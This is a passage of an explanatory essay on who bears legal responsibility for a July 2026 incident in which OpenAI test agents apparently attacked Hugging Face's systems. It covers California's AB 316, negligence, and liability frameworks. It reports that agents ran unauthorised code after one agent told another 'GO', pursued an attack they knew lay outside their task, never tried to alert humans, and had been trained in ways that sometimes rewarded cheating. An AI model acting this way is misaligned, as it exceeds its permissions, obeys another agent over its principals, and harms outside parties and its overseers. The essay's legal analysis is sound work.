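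Poor communication explains only some of what happened. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then another agent wrote "GO" on the message board and set a deadline of six minutes. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI hadn't given permission, and checking with OpenAI would have corrected the mistake. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. But many agents already knew that the attack was outside their task, so they had enough information about what OpenAI wanted and still pursued something else.

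### Responsibility without a settled goal

Courts can assign responsibility for such an attack without deciding whose goal it served. In civil cases over harm allegedly caused by an AI system, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used the system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law's definition of AI covers systems with "explicit or implicit objectives", so nobody has to establish exactly what the objective was.

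OpenAI said the July incident was evidence that AI agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". If someone harmed by the attack sued under this law, OpenAI couldn't use the agents' autonomy as a defence. It could still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or present evidence that someone else was partly at fault.

No published ruling seems to have applied the law yet. Two 2026 rulings in other cases against OpenAI were procedural and did not decide who was responsible for the alleged harm. In February, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases that allege psychological harm from ChatGPT (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In April, a federal judge allowed a lawsuit over two deaths to proceed alongside a similar case in a state court (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Defend Federal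 Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths*, 2026).

Negligence is a likely basis for claims about AI agents. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports a discussion of the July attack in which Aaron Rieke, a former official of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that the legal focus would be on the company's conduct. A negligence claim generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury, none of which depends on the AI's goals. Criminal law usually requires a particular state of mind, but the state of mind must be a person's or a company's, and the panel warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent broke the law.

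Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, proposes tracing responsibility through five layers of human choices. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* reports that, in his view, this doesn't require deciding whether a machine thinks. The table applies his layers to the July attack, using facts from OpenAI and METR.

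| Layer | What happened in the July 2026 case |
|---|---|
| Objective | OpenAI chose a test that rewarded agents for retrieving a flag |
| Training | OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded cheating |
| Deployment | OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its public products |
| Instructions | The agents' instructions told them to use only the intended weakness |
| Continuing care | An OpenAI team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage in July didn't recognise how serious this was |

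A court could establish all of this from records and testimony. Evidence about the agents' goals might still help show that the harm was foreseeable. If a company knows that its models tend to cheat when a task is too hard, it has more reason to expect trouble from a test with impossible tasks. But knowing about the tendency is enough to give it that reason, whether cheating is the model's goal or a means to one.

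Weinstock and two colleagues at Harvard take a similar approach, comparing AI systems to dogs in medieval English law. They would classify a system by how much risk it poses and whether a person or organisation can be held responsible for it. The owner of a dangerous dog can be responsible for a bite, whatever the dog was trying to do. The approach works less well when there is no clear owner, as with a freely available model that thousands of developers have copied and modified.

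The party whose instructions rank highest may not be the one that pays for an AI's mistakes. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a large AI provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for those mistakes. Such terms can settle who pays between the provider and its customer, but an injured outsider hasn't agreed to them. The article also describes a bill that two US senators announced in October 2026, which could make companies liable, in some cases criminally, when AI agents they build or run hack other systems.

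The division between the person and the AI can matter again when a court compares the fault of several parties. Under the Californian law, a developer may present evidence that a user's instructions contributed to the harm, and the user may reply that the instructions were clear and the model misread them. The court would then have to separate the effect of bad wording from the effect of misreading, as researchers try to do in experiments. Unlike the researchers, it may have to assign each party a percentage of the fault even when the evidence doesn't determine one.
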